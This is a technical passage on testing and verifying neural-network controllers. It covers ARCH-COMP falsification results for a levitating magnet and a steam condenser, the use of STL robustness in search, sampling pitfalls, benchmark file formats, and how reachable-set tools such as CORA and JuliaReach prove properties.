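Another version uses β = 0.04, which widens the band for Ref = 2 to 0.085. Any run that violates this version also violates the original. In such a run, the error exceeds the wider bound at some moment and does not return within it soon enough and stay there for one second. The narrower band lies inside the wider one, so the same is true of the narrower band. Violations of the wider version are therefore rarer and harder to find.

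### The start-up test and the steam condenser

A third requirement for the magnet, called NNx, covers only the first three seconds, with Ref between 1.95 and 2.05:

eventually[0,1] (Pos > 3.2)
and eventually[1,1.5] always[0,0.5] (1.75 < Pos < 2.25)
and always[2,3] (1.825 < Pos < 2.175)

The magnet's position must rise above 3.2 at some point in the first second. It must then stay within 0.25 of position 2 for half a second, starting between 1 s and 1.5 s. From 2 s to 3 s it must stay within 0.175 of position 2. These three requirements have horizons of 1, 2 and 3 s, so the whole specification has a horizon of 3 s.

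The condition on the first second is odd because it requires a large overshoot. A controller that brought the magnet smoothly to its target would violate NNx. The formula describes one particular start-up movement, so a violation might mean that the magnet settled too late or only that it did not overshoot enough. The robustness of each of the three parts would show which, since the robustness of the whole formula is the smallest of the three values.

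The other benchmark with a neural controller is a steam condenser with a recurrent network. Its input can vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, and the requirement is

always[30,35] (87 ≤ pressure and pressure ≤ 87.5).

It places no condition on the first 30 s. Its robustness is at most 0.25, which it reaches when the pressure stays exactly in the middle of the range.

### Searching for a violation

Robustness turns falsification into an optimisation problem. A tool picks an input, such as a sequence of target positions, simulates the loop and computes the robustness of the run. It then changes the input to reduce this number, and stops when the number is negative.

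The tools with results for the magnet search in different ways:

- ARIsTEO fits a cheap approximation of the model, searches that, and tries the violations it finds on the real model.
- ATheNA combines robustness with a score that an engineer writes by hand. For the main magnet requirement, 80% of the weight is on the hand-written part, which favours a low target position at 20 s.
- ForeSee treats the parts of a formula separately, for a reason explained below.
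- GLLMPro gives a large language model, GPT-5, the requirement and the robustness of earlier attempts, and asks it for new inputs.
- Ψ-TaLiRo uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the robustness to decide where to look next.

Each tool ran ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. With free inputs ("instance 1"), participants chose the signal's shape, but the magnet's target could jump at most once every 3 s. With fixed-format inputs ("instance 2"), the target had exactly three constant segments. The table shows the number of trials that found a violation, with the mean number of simulations in brackets. A dash means no result.

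| Method | β = 0.03, free | β = 0.04, free | β = 0.03, fixed | β = 0.04, fixed | NNx, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 10 (38.6) | – | 10 (277.2) | – | 8 (457.1) |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (25.0) | 0 | 10 (129.2) | 4 (357.8) | 10 (141.5) |
| ATheNA | 10 (198.3) | 0 | 10 (52.9) | 1 (305.0) | 10 (227.6) |
| ForeSee | 10 (72.9) | 9 (326.1) | 10 (126.6) | 5 (808.8) | 0 |
| GLLMPro | – | – | 10 (158.2) | 10 (170.1) | – |
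| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 (366.9) | 0 | 10 (75.9) | 0 | 10 (143.7) |

No tool violated NNx with free inputs, and none violated the steam condenser's requirement with either kind.

The controller does not meet the main requirement at β = 0.03, since even random search found a violation in every trial. With free inputs, random search needed fewer simulations than any tool that also succeeded every time. ARIsTEO's mean of 25.0 simulations was lower, but it excludes the seven trials in which ARIsTEO failed.

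The wider band separates the methods much more clearly. With free inputs, only ForeSee found violations, and with fixed-format inputs, only GLLMPro found one in every trial. Ψ-TaLiRo was at a disadvantage because it had to split one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model. Its results are also from 2025 because the team submitted no new ones.

### What a failed search shows

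A violating run shows that the model breaks its requirement, but a search that finds none doesn't show that the model meets it. No tool falsified the steam condenser requirement in 2026, but a tool called FReaK had done so the year before in all ten trials with free inputs, after 45.1 simulations on average (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*). FReaK also falsified NNx and the β = 0.04 requirement in every trial with free inputs. It did not take part in 2026, so the zeros in that year's results partly reflect which teams entered.

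The 2019 results for the condenser differ even more between tools. With free inputs and a limit of 300 simulations per trial, S-TaLiRo found a violation in all 50 trials, while three other tools, one of them in two configurations, found none. Ernst and colleagues note that S-TaLiRo replaced its usual search here with a combination of simulated annealing (a randomised global search) and a local search that follows gradients.

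The table also contains evidence that a zero can be misleading. If the three segments of the fixed format are equally long, the target jumps only about every 13 s, which is also allowed for free inputs. GLLMPro's violations at β = 0.04 therefore show that violations exist among the free inputs, even though ARIsTEO, ATheNA and Ψ-TaLiRo found none there.

If 1,500 independent inputs from a random search all satisfy a requirement, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.2% of inputs drawn in the same way violate it. This reasoning does not apply to a guided search, because its inputs are not independent.

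Part-X, another algorithm in Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates the share of violating inputs with 95% confidence bounds. For the magnet at β = 0.03, its bounds are 48% to 88% with free inputs and 0% to 13.6% with the fixed format. Random search took a mean of 38.6 attempts with free inputs, which corresponds to a much lower share of about 2.6%. The two methods probably generate free inputs differently, so each share applies only to the inputs that method searches.

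Part-X's lower and upper bounds are both 0 for the condenser with free inputs, although FReaK found violations there. The bounds are also both 0 for a requirement on the spacing of the five cars, even though Part-X itself found violations in nine of ten trials. An upper bound of zero therefore indicates that violations are very rare, not that they are impossible.

### Discrete time and dense time

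The definitions of "always" and "eventually" refer to every moment in an interval, which is the dense-time reading. A program that works with samples checks only some of these moments, and the discrete-time reading treats the sampled moments as the only ones.

The cart from an earlier section shows the difference. It swings between −0.5 and 0.5 but is at position 0 at every full second.

| Formula | Robustness at full seconds only | Robustness in dense time |
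|---|---|---|
| always[0,2] (position < 0.4) | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| eventually[0,2] (position > 0.4) | −0.4 | 0.1 |

Checking a signal only at sampled times can miss violations of a plain "always", but every violation it finds is real. For a plain "eventually", the check catches every real violation but can also report a false one, because the condition may be true only between samples.

FalCAuN, a tool that turns signals into sequences of symbols and learns a finite-state model from them, reads requirements in discrete time and ignores what happens between observations. In 2026, its time steps ranged from 0.5 s for a pacemaker to 5 s for the five cars. Khandait and colleagues could not confirm some of the violations it reported and attribute this to the discrete-time reading. For example, one requirement for the cars is that at every moment up to 70 s, the gap between the last two cars reaches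 15 within the next 30 s. If the gap reaches 15 only briefly between two observations, FalCAuN can report a violation where there is none. The tool can account for the highest and lowest values between observations, but this prevents the error only if the temporal operators are not nested.

A coarse time step can also make part of a formula meaningless. The fuel controller's requirement detects a sudden opening of the throttle with

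(throttle < 8.8) and eventually[0,0.05] (throttle > 40).

With one sample per second, the 0.05 s interval contains only the current sample. The throttle would then have to be below 8.8 and above 40 at once, so the program would never detect an opening. This is why FalCAuN cannot handle such formulas.

Sampling is safe if the signal cannot change much between samples. If samples are Δ seconds apart, every moment is within Δ/2 seconds of one. If the predicate's value also changes by at most L per second, the true robustness of "always" is at most L·Δ/2 below the sampled robustness. The cart's speed never exceeds 2, so with samples every 0.01 s, the competition's standard step, the difference is at most 0.01. With samples every second, it could be up to 1, which is more than the sampled margin of 0.4. Fainekos's *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* develops a framework for testing continuous-time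 requirements with discrete-time analysis alone.

### Implications that hold vacuously

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, and engineers then say that it holds vacuously. For example, if the magnet's target stays constant and the magnet is within the band from 1 s onwards, the main requirement holds without testing how the controller recovers from an error.

A benchmark for an automatic transmission has a requirement where this is easy to overlook:

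(always[0,30] engine speed < 3000) → (always[0,4] vehicle speed < 35)

Any run in which the engine reaches 3000 revolutions per minute satisfies the formula, however fast the car goes in the first four seconds, so even a thousand such runs would not test the speed limit. A simple precaution is to count the runs in which the condition was true. One can also search for a run in which the condition is true by falsifying its negation.

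Robustness does not reveal the problem, because a vacuously satisfied requirement can have high robustness. For example, if the engine reaches only 4000, the robustness is at least 1000.

### Signals of different scale

The same formula shows how one signal can mask another. Its robustness is the larger of two numbers: the highest engine speed minus 3000, and 35 minus the highest vehicle speed in the first four seconds.

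| Run | Highest engine speed | Highest vehicle speed | Two values | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3400 | 30 | 400 and 5 | 400 |
| B | 3400 | 40 | 400 and −5 | 400 |
| C | 2900 | 40 | −100 and −5 | −5 |

Run B is closer to a violation than run A, because it already breaks the speed limit and only the engine speed has to come down. But both runs have a robustness of 400, so the higher vehicle speed does not improve the optimiser's objective. The optimiser may reduce the engine speed by slowing the car, which makes it harder to get the car's speed above 35.

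ForeSee was built to address this problem. It selects a sequence of subformulas, uses true-or-false results for some and numerical robustness for others, and searches for the selection that works best. This avoids comparing values from different parts of the formula. A simpler remedy is to divide each signal by its typical range, which changes the size of the robustness but not its sign.

### Two set-based properties in STL

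The navigation benchmark requires a robot to avoid an obstacle for 6 s and to be in a goal region at the end. Let "obstacle" mean that x and y are both between 1 and 2, and "goal" that both are between −0.5 and 0.5. In STL, the requirement is

always[0,6] (not obstacle) and always[6,6] goal.

The version in which the robot must avoid the obstacle only until it arrives needed nested conditions in the language of sets. With "until" it is short:

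(not obstacle) until[0,6] goal

STL also adds a margin, called robustness. For a robot at (3, 3), "not obstacle" has a robustness of 1, because x and y each exceed the obstacle's upper bound by 1. The straight-line distance to the obstacle's corner is 1.41, so here too robustness differs from distance.

The unicycle must reach a small region within 10 s:

eventually[0,10] (|x| ≤ 0.6 and |y| ≤ 0.2 and |heading| ≤ 0.06 and |speed| ≤ 0.3)

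The robustness of this formula cannot exceed 0.06, because "and" takes the smallest value and the heading has the narrowest range. The scale problem also arises here, because the formula compares an angle with lengths and a speed.

Neither formula contains the plant's equations, the network, the control period or the initial set. The unicycle's formula also omits the error w in the acceleration, so it doesn't specify whether w may vary during the run. Rousseas and Dimarogonas state the dynamics dx/dt = f(x, u) separately from the formula, which is true or false for one trajectory. The words "for every run" are not part of the logic. Rousseas and Dimarogonas use formulas to design controllers, so they look for an input that makes the formula true, whereas a falsification tool looks for one that makes it false. To verify the formula, a tool must cover every trajectory, which *Fully Automated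 Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) does for linear systems.

An STL formula is evaluated on each run separately, so the unicycle's formula lets runs reach the goal at different times. STL cannot express that all runs are in the goal at the same unspecified time, because that is a property of the whole set of runs.

The formula also omits limits on the inputs, which can determine whether a requirement is achievable. Kötz and colleagues falsified the magnet's requirement at β = 0.04 in all ten trials, after an average of 2.4 simulations. Their method learns equations for the loop from a few runs and then computes the input with the lowest robustness. They let it choose any target between 1 and 3, without the competition's rule that jumps must be at least 3 s apart, and the resulting targets change so often that the magnet never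 settles. No controller could meet the requirement without such a rule, because if the target jumps between 1 and 3 every half second, the magnet cannot stay close to it for a full second.

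## What benchmark packages use in place of a common property format

The AINNCS benchmarks specify properties in plain text, and each team rewrites them in its own tool's language. There is no equivalent of VNN-COMP's query files. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the 2026 package contains the specification in a plain text file, plant equations in a plain format such as a MATLAB function, and networks in up to three formats.

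The networks come in ONNX, MATLAB's .mat format and the proposer's original format, except that TORA's sigmoid and tanh controllers have no ONNX version. According to CORA's *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, CORA imports ONNX and several older formats, while JuliaReach's scripts load some of the same controllers from .polar files.

The organisers also correct the packages over time. VeriVITAL, a Vanderbilt University research group that helps run the category, has a page for the 2020 package, *ARCH-COMP2020*. It directs readers to the 2021 version, which fixes typos and other minor issues. A team that encoded a property from the older text has to read the newer version to find such corrections.

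### One property in two tools

For cruise control, the text requires D_rel ≥ D_safe for 5 s, where D_rel is the distance to the lead car and D_safe = 10 + 1.4·v_ego. JuliaReach moves all the variables to one side:

x_lead − x_ego − 1.4·v_ego ≥ 10

The states that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The script therefore needs only the number 10 and a list of coefficients, (1, 0, 0, −1, −1.4, 0, 0), with one entry for each state variable of the two cars and one for the command. It draws a box around each computed set and tests whether the box lies inside the half-space.

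NNV, a tool from the Vanderbilt group, took part in 2025 but not in 2026. VeriVITAL's *Control Systems* shows how to check the same property with it. The user asks for the reachable sets over 50 control steps and then writes a loop that goes through them. In the version in VeriVITAL's *Neural Network Control Systems*, a variable called `safe` starts as true, and the loop changes it to false if this condition is met for any set:

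```
if ~verify_specification(reachSets{t}(s), safety_spec)
```

The two encodings differ from each other in several details.

| | Text | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap exactly at the limit | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed, according to a comment in the code |
| Horizon | 5 s | 5 time units | 50 control steps |
| Times that the sets cover | – | Whole time intervals | "At each time step", according to the documentation |
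| Where the property is | Text file | Function in the script | Loop in the script |

The strict inequality matters only for a run that touches the limit. Which times the property covers could matter more, because checking only at the control steps would miss a violation between them.

The meaning of `safe = false` also depends on how NNV computed the sets. The example uses over-approximations, and *NNV 2.0* (Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues) explains that the tool may then return "uncertain". The loop has only two outcomes, so a reader could mistake a failed proof for a collision.

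The AINNCS teams publish their code. JuliaReach's *ARCH2025 AINNCS* package, for example, runs all of the team's 2025 benchmarks in under two hours. Rerunning the code reproduces the result, but it also repeats the team's encoding, so it would not reveal a discrepancy like the narrower sideways limit in JuliaReach's airplane script.

### What plain text costs

The Attitude Control entry first requires the body to avoid an unsafe box and then requires a proof that avoidance fails, so each team must choose between contradictory tasks. A team that followed the second sentence would search for a run that enters the box. JuliaReach's *Attitude Control* instead tries to prove that the body avoids the box, by testing whether the computed sets are disjoint from it.

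The same contradiction may explain immrax's result, which the table lists as "falsified" and the text describes as a successful verification. Continuous feedback could account for the table's verdict. Both statements could also be correct, because a team that aims to show that the specification fails might say it has "verified the benchmark" when it finds a violation. The published plot does not settle the question, because it shows only two of the six variables and the body is unsafe only when all six are in their intervals.

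A file with separate fields for the property and the expected verdict would have prevented the contradiction in the benchmark's description. It would also help with omissions, such as the missing control period in the CartPole entry. The entry gives only a controller "latency" of 0.02 s, which would normally mean the delay between a reading and the command based on it. Sasaki and colleagues' remark about the benchmark's frequent control steps suggests that they mean the control period.

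The results have no common format either. CORA proved the CartPole property only for a smaller initial set, with each of the four intervals cut to 40% of its width and the total volume to 2.6% of the original. Its table lists the benchmark as verified, with an asterisk. JuliaReach's table lists its partial proofs for the quadrotor and docking benchmarks as unknown, so counting check marks would credit CORA for a partial proof but not JuliaReach. CROWN-Reach's table has an entry called "Balancing", which is not the name of any benchmark and is presumably CartPole.

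### Executable models and a validator

The falsification category uses executable models, STL formulas and rules for running the models. Khandait and colleagues specify the range and permitted shape of every input signal, the minimum simulation time and the sampling step.

An executable model already contains the plant, the controller and the connection between them, so a team can't forget to scale the network's output or choose the wrong control period. However, a tool that computes reachable sets needs the equations, and a simulation program only runs them. The models also depend on commercial software. Participants used different versions of Simulink, and the organisers plan to admit Python models so that tools incompatible with Simulink can take part.

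For every trial, a team reports the benchmark, the initial conditions, the input signal and whether this input should violate the requirement. It can add the robustness value and the output signal. Since 2021, the organisers have run the reported inputs through an independent validator, which checks that

- the inputs are within the permitted ranges,
- the verdict is correct, and
- the reported robustness is consistent with the verdict.

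This check does not depend on how the team encoded the requirement, as rerunning the team's code would. If a tool interprets a formula incorrectly, it will report violations that the validator does not confirm.

The validator is still at an early stage and does not yet support the aircraft benchmark or the five synthetic ones. It did not confirm the violations that ARIsTEO and ATheNA reported for the levitating magnet, and Khandait and colleagues do not explain why. Part-X reported violations of two fuel-controller requirements in all ten trials, but the validator confirmed none of them. For the same two requirements, it confirmed all ten violations found by the other algorithm in Ψ-TaLiRo.

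### The throttle at 61.2 degrees

One unconfirmed result led the organisers to a fault in the reporting format. A requirement for the fuel controller applies only when the throttle angle is at least 0 and below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO found violations with the throttle just below this upper limit. The exported file stored a limited number of digits, so the angle became exactly 61.2 and the validator rejected the input as out of range. Khandait and colleagues conclude that the participants and the validator were both right.

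An angle of 61.1999998, for example, rounds to 61.2000 at four decimal places. The organisers could not allow 61.2, because the controller switches to another mode at that angle, and a different requirement covers angles from 61.2 to 81.2.

They had limited the precision to keep the files small. A format that stored the shape of a signal instead of its samples could avoid this trade-off. The fuel benchmark's throttle signal has ten constant segments and its engine speed is constant, so eleven numbers describe the whole input. Sampling both signals every 0.01 s for 50 s takes about 10,000 numbers. A file with only eleven numbers could stay small even if it stored each to 17 significant digits, which is enough to reproduce any 64-bit floating-point number exactly.

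AINNCS could use a similar validator for its falsified properties. JuliaReach's violation of the airplane property starts from the highest corner of the initial set, so twelve numbers determine the entire run. Another program could repeat the run with its own equation solver. Verified properties have no evidence this short, because the proof depends on every set the tool computed.

### Existing formats for plants

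A hybrid automaton is a model with a finite number of modes, differential equations for each mode and rules for switching between them. It can represent a sample-and-hold loop with a clock c as an additional variable. For the navigation robot, which has a control period of 0.2 s, the rules are:

- Between readings, dc/dt = 1, du₁/dt = 0 and du₂/dt = 0, so the clock runs and the commands stay constant.
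- When c reaches 0.2, the automaton sets (u₁, u₂) to the network's output for the current state and resets c to 0.

A format that allows only ordinary formulas would need the whole network written out to express its output. The navigation controller has four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and two outputs, which makes 4,610 weights and biases. Johnson's slides on NNV therefore describe the plant and the network separately, with the plant as a hybrid automaton in a format such as SpaceEx's and the network in ONNX.

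SpaceEx is an older tool for hybrid systems whose XML model format other tools can read. CORA has imported the format directly since 2018. A tutorial on CPS-VO, a website for research on cyber-physical systems, simplifies a car's steering equations because SpaceEx can analyse only linear or affine models. The format itself may not have this limit, since Johnson also lists nonlinear plants and passes them to CORA. SpaceEx reads the initial and forbidden states from a separate configuration file, so the property is not part of the model.

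JANI, a JSON-based format for exchanging automata models, can hold properties in the same file as the model. Researchers have used it for planning problems in which a neural network, stored in a separate file, chooses the next action. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, describes a methodology but does not define a file format.

### Specification objects inside the tools

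The verification tools have their own data structures for closed loops, which already contain most of what a common file would need. According to JuliaHub's documentation, JuliaReach's `ControlledPlant` has fields for the plant with its initial set, the controller, the roles of the variables, the control period, and any processing before or after the network. JuliaReach's TORA script uses this processing to shift or scale the controllers' outputs.

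NNV's object has an initial set, a control period and a `feedbackMap`, which lists which plant outputs go to which network inputs. This list is not enough for CartPole, whose network reads the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, unless the plant provides those two values as outputs.

In the pendulum script, JuliaReach stores the horizon, the unsafe states and a test function together in a `Specification`. The property applies only from 0.5 s, which the function implements by skipping earlier reachable sets. Another tool would have to interpret the Julia code to find this start time.

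CORA has a `specification` object that labels a set as unsafe, which makes the property much easier to read, but the set can still be wrong. CORA's *Example*, a tutorial on recognising handwritten digits, subtracts the correct digit's score from all ten scores, so the correct digit's value becomes 0 and the others should be negative. The unsafe set, as printed, contains only outputs in which all ten values are at least 0. If one wrong digit has the value 5 and another has −3, the network has misclassified the image, but the output is outside the unsafe set. The specification needs a separate unsafe set for each wrong digit, just as a VNN-LIB query needs a separate alternative for each.

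The table shows where each approach stores the parts of the problem.

| Approach | Plant | Network | Control period | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AINNCS package | MATLAB function or similar | ONNX, .mat, original format | Written description | Text file |
| Falsification package | Simulink model | In the model | In the model | STL formula in a table |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | Arithmetic formula for the next state | ONNX | Implicit in that formula | Assertions about a fixed number of steps |
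| SpaceEx format with ONNX | Hybrid automaton | Separate file | Clock in the automaton | Separate configuration file |
| JuliaReach | `ControlledPlant` | `ControlledPlant` | `ControlledPlant` | Julia function |
| NNV | Closed-loop object | Closed-loop object | Closed-loop object | Loop written by the user |

### Two proposals and a draft

Sasaki and colleagues suggest two ways to improve the AINNCS packages. One is a standard format for control systems, similar to VNN-LIB, that would state the input set and the type of property, such as safety, reach or avoid. They hope this would make it easier for new tools to enter. The other is a single file containing the feedback connection, the control period and the specification, so that tools could run the benchmarks automatically. They present both as options for the future and do not define a syntax for either.

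The navigation benchmark shows what such a file would have to contain. The following sketch uses an invented syntax and file name, and combines the two proposals:

```
plant:
  states:            x, y, theta, nu
  commands:          u1, u2
  dynamics:          x'     = nu * cos(theta)
                     y'     = nu * sin(theta)
                     theta' = u1
                     nu'    = u2
  disturbances:      none

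controller:
  file:              nav_robust.onnx
  checksum:          (identifies the exact file)
  inputs, in order:  x, y, theta, nu
  outputs, in order: u1, u2
  scaling:           none

loop:
  period:            0.2 s
  first reading:     0 s
  delay:             0 s
  between readings:  hold the last command

initial set:
  x in [2.9, 3.1],  y in [2.9, 3.1],  theta = 0,  nu = 0

property:
  must hold for:     every initial state
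  time:              continuous
  obstacle:          1 <= x <= 2  and  1 <= y <= 2
  goal:              -0.5 <= x <= 0.5  and  -0.5 <= y <= 0.5
  formula:           always[0,6] (not obstacle)  and  always[6,6] goal
```

Several of these lines specify details that the benchmark's description leaves the reader to infer. The description gives 0.2 s as the sampling time used in training, and the reader has to assume that the finished controller runs at the same rate. The network receives all four states, but the description does not explicitly give their order. It does not mention a delay, so presumably there is none.

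The checksum is there because the benchmark has two controllers, called "standard" and "robust", that differ only in their weights, and a result is of little use unless it identifies which one was used. CORA verified the robust controller in 2.3 s but needed 412 s for the standard one, which JuliaReach could not verify.

The formula is in STL, whose operators already have exact definitions, so the format would not need a new property language. The file also has to state that the property must hold for every initial state and disturbance, and whether time is continuous, because the formula leaves these out. These statements need a formal semantics, which VNN-LIB lacked until version 2.0.

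A results file could use the same names. It would contain the verdict, the part of the initial set that the proof covers and, for a falsified property, the starting state and any disturbances. For this robot, the starting values of x and y would be enough to describe a violating run, because nothing else varies at the start.

A small formula language would be enough for the twelve benchmarks. Eleven of them need only the four arithmetic operations, sine, cosine, tangent and, for the docking limit, a square root. VerticalCAS is much harder to support because it runs in discrete time, switches between nine networks and gives the pilot a choice. CORA and JuliaReach do not support multiple controllers in discrete time, and both teams wrote special programs for the benchmark. A format's designers would have to decide whether to add all of these features for VerticalCAS alone or leave that benchmark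 out.

### The case for plain files

Sasaki and colleagues have found it "more useful and convenient" to share plants in a plain format from which participants can easily extract the equations. Encoding them also takes limited work. The 2026 results for the four tools cover 39 of the 48 possible tool-benchmark pairs, and the returning teams had already done most of the encoding because the suite has not changed since 2024. A new format would require them to write and maintain a parser, and they would still have to choose settings by hand, such as how finely to split the initial set.

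Encoding a problem by hand can also make it better suited to a particular tool. One of the quadrotor model's twelve state variables is the yaw rate, the speed at which the drone turns about its vertical axis. With the benchmark's constants, this rate starts at zero and never changes, so JuliaReach's script leaves out every term that contains it, which simplifies several equations. A program that translated a standard file would keep these terms unless it could detect that they are zero.

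Hand-written encodings can also protect against errors in the source. JuliaReach's script, for example, does not contain the sign error in the published VerticalCAS equation. If every tool had automatically loaded the equation from the same file, they could all have analysed the same wrong system and agreed on the result.

These arguments are stronger for the plant than for the property. A team gains little from rewriting "avoid this box for 3 s" by hand, and most of the problems above concern the property, the control period or the initial set. The organisers could adopt their second proposal by moving only these three items from the text into a structured file and sharing the plants as they do now. New participants would still have to translate the equations, but they could test their translation by comparing its simulations with those of the MATLAB function.

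## Checking a stated property with reachable sets

The usual way to verify a closed-loop property is to compute sets that contain every possible trajectory and compare them with the sets in the property. All four AINNCS tools of 2026 do this. The computed sets, also called enclosures, over-approximate the true reachable sets.

### One control period at a time

The computation starts from the initial set and repeats three steps for every control period:

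1. Compute a set that contains the network's output for every state in the current set.
2. Compute sets that contain every state the plant can pass through while it holds any of these commands, under every allowed disturbance.
3. Use the set at the end of the period as the current set for the next one.

The second step produces one set for the moment of the next reading and further sets for the time intervals before it. A proof about all times needs the interval sets. For example, the cart that is at position 0 at every full second hits a wall in between, and only an interval set would include the impact. Shorter intervals can give tighter sets, but Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2025), in *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic*, note that small steps can also take more time and add error.

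VerticalCAS needs an extra check in the first step because its networks choose between nine advisories. CROWN-Reach bounds the nine scores and checks that the same advisory has the highest score for every state in the set. If either of two advisories could have the highest score, a tool would have to follow both.

The tools represent sets in several ways:

- A box gives each variable its own interval.
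- A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of line segments, which makes it a box-like shape with slanted sides.
- A polynomial zonotope also allows products of the segments' parameters, so its sides can curve.
- A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. CROWN-Reach also uses Taylor models for the plant and combines them with upper and lower bounds on the network's output that are linear functions of its input.

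### Keeping the command tied to the state

Boxes are the simplest of these sets, but they do not record how one variable depends on another. In the small loop, the next state is x + 0.5·u with u = −x. If x is between −1 and 1, so is u. A computation that treats the two as independent intervals allows x = 1 together with u = 1, although the controller outputs u = −1 when x = 1. The computation encloses the next state in [−1.5, 1.5], and this interval grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step, while the true set halves.

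A zonotope keeps the connection, at the price of a smaller error from the ReLU functions. For any z between −r and r,

z/2 ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + r/2.

The network's output is ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). Applying the bounds to both terms gives

u = −x + e, where e is between −r/2 and r/2.

The next state is then 0.5·x + 0.5·e, which lies between −0.75·r and 0.75·r. The enclosure shrinks, though more slowly than the true set.

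| Step | True set | Zonotope | Independent intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.75 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±0.56 | ±2.25 |
| 3 | ±0.125 | ±0.42 | ±3.38 |

Splitting the initial set at zero removes the remaining error. On [0, 1] the network follows the single formula u = −x, so the zonotope computation is exact and gives [0, 0.5]. The other half gives [−0.5, 0].

NNV can do this splitting automatically with star sets, another way to represent sets. Its exact method splits a set in two wherever the input of a ReLU neuron can be positive or negative. In their paper on NNV 2.0, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared this method with an approximate one on 90 single-pass queries about ACAS Xu. They resolved all 90 with the exact method and 67 with the approximate one, but the exact method took about 820 times as long for one property and 140 times as long for the other.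 A closed loop can require much more computation, because the pieces from one control step can split again at the next.

### The test for each kind of property

An enclosure that avoids the unsafe set proves safety. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) states this as a lemma, and *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) extends the reasoning to reach-avoid properties. The table lists the tests, where U is the unsafe set, S the permitted set, G the goal, D the deadline and T the horizon.

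| Property | What proves it | What refutes it, for one enclosed run |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Every set up to T is disjoint from U | At some time, the enclosure is entirely inside U |
| Containment | Every set up to T is inside S | At some time, the enclosure is entirely outside S |
| Goal at time T | The set at T is inside G | The enclosure at T is disjoint from G |
| Reaching within a window | At some time in the window, the set is inside G | The enclosure is disjoint from G for the whole window |
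| Reaching by D and staying until T | Every set from D to T is inside G | At some time from D to T, the enclosure is disjoint from G |
| Reach-avoid | The tests for safety and reaching both succeed | Either part is refuted |

The test for reaching proves that all runs are in the goal at the same time. If runs arrive at different times, a tool can split the initial set and test each part separately, as in the earlier example with the goal [0.2, 0.4].

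Many of these comparisons need only a short calculation. Suppose a zonotope has centre c and segments that extend from the centre by ±g₁, ±g₂ and so on. It lies in the half-space a·x ≥ b exactly when

a·c − |a·g₁| − |a·g₂| − … ≥ b.

In cruise control, x_lead − x_ego − 1.4·v_ego must stay at or above 10. At the centre of the initial set, its value is 100 − 10.5 − 1.4·30.1 = 47.36. The three uncertain variables can reduce it by at most 10 + 0.5 + 0.14 = 10.64, so its minimum over the initial set is 36.72 and the set passes the test.

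The last column applies to a single violating run, which the tool encloses to rule out numerical error. JuliaReach refuted the double pendulum's stricter property this way in 0.4 s. It started from the highest value of every variable and found a violation within eighteen of the twenty control periods.

### Why a tool returns "unknown"

A verdict of "unknown" describes the tool's enclosure and not the loop, so a tighter enclosure can settle the same question.

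In the small loop, the property "after one step the state is between −0.6 and 0.6" is true. Independent intervals give [−1.5, 1.5] and a single zonotope gives [−0.75, 0.75]. Both ranges extend beyond the stated bounds, so the verdict is unknown in both cases. Two zonotopes, one for each half of the initial set, prove the property.

Lin and colleagues argue that common set representations can be too coarse to certify loops that are safe, and compute the backward reachable tube with Hamilton-Jacobi analysis instead. For a neural controller, a verification tool first bounds the commands the network could give at each state under any allowed estimation error. The analysis then uses the worst command within these bounds. For each state, it gives a lower bound on the STL robustness of "always outside the failure set" for runs that start there, and a positive bound proves that those runs are safe.

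This method avoids pushing sets forward through the loop, but its bounds on the commands can still be too wide. Its usual solvers also store the numbers on a grid. With 50 points per variable, four state variables need about 6 million grid points, and the quadrotor's twelve would need about 2·10²⁰.

### Verdicts and times in 2026

The table shows selected AINNCS results from Sasaki and colleagues. It omits immrax, which analysed a different loop. "Pieces" are the parts into which a tool split the initial set.

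| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Verified, 3.2 s | Verified, 2.9 s | Verified, 0.5 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | Verified, 9.0 s | Verified, 2.9 s, 12 pieces | Verified, 66 s, 240 pieces |
| Airplane | Falsified, 6.8 s | Falsified, 6.1 s | Falsified, 1.9 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | Verified, 412 s | Verified, 135 s, 640 pieces | Not verified |
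| Navigation, robust controller | Verified, 2.3 s | Verified, 22 s, 25 pieces | Verified, 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | Verified, 33 s | Verified, 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | Smaller initial set only, 9.5 s |
| CartPole | Smaller initial set only, 227 s | Unknown, 6.5 s | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown, 95 s | No result | Smaller initial set only, 7.5 s |

The navigation results show how much a network's weights affect the difficulty of verifying it. The first controller came from standard reinforcement learning on individual states. The second came from training that represented uncertainty about a state as a set and updated the weights using the whole set. CORA verified the second controller about 180 times faster than the first, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces instead of 640. Training on sets probably makes the commands vary less between neighbouring states, which keeps the enclosures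 small.

No tool is fastest on every benchmark. CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but CROWN-Reach was three times faster than CORA on the standard navigation controller. Splitting the set of starting states is one reason for the long times. The quadrotor has six uncertain starting values, so cutting each interval in half gives 64 pieces. CROWN-Reach split each of the three position intervals into eight parts and one of the velocity intervals into two.

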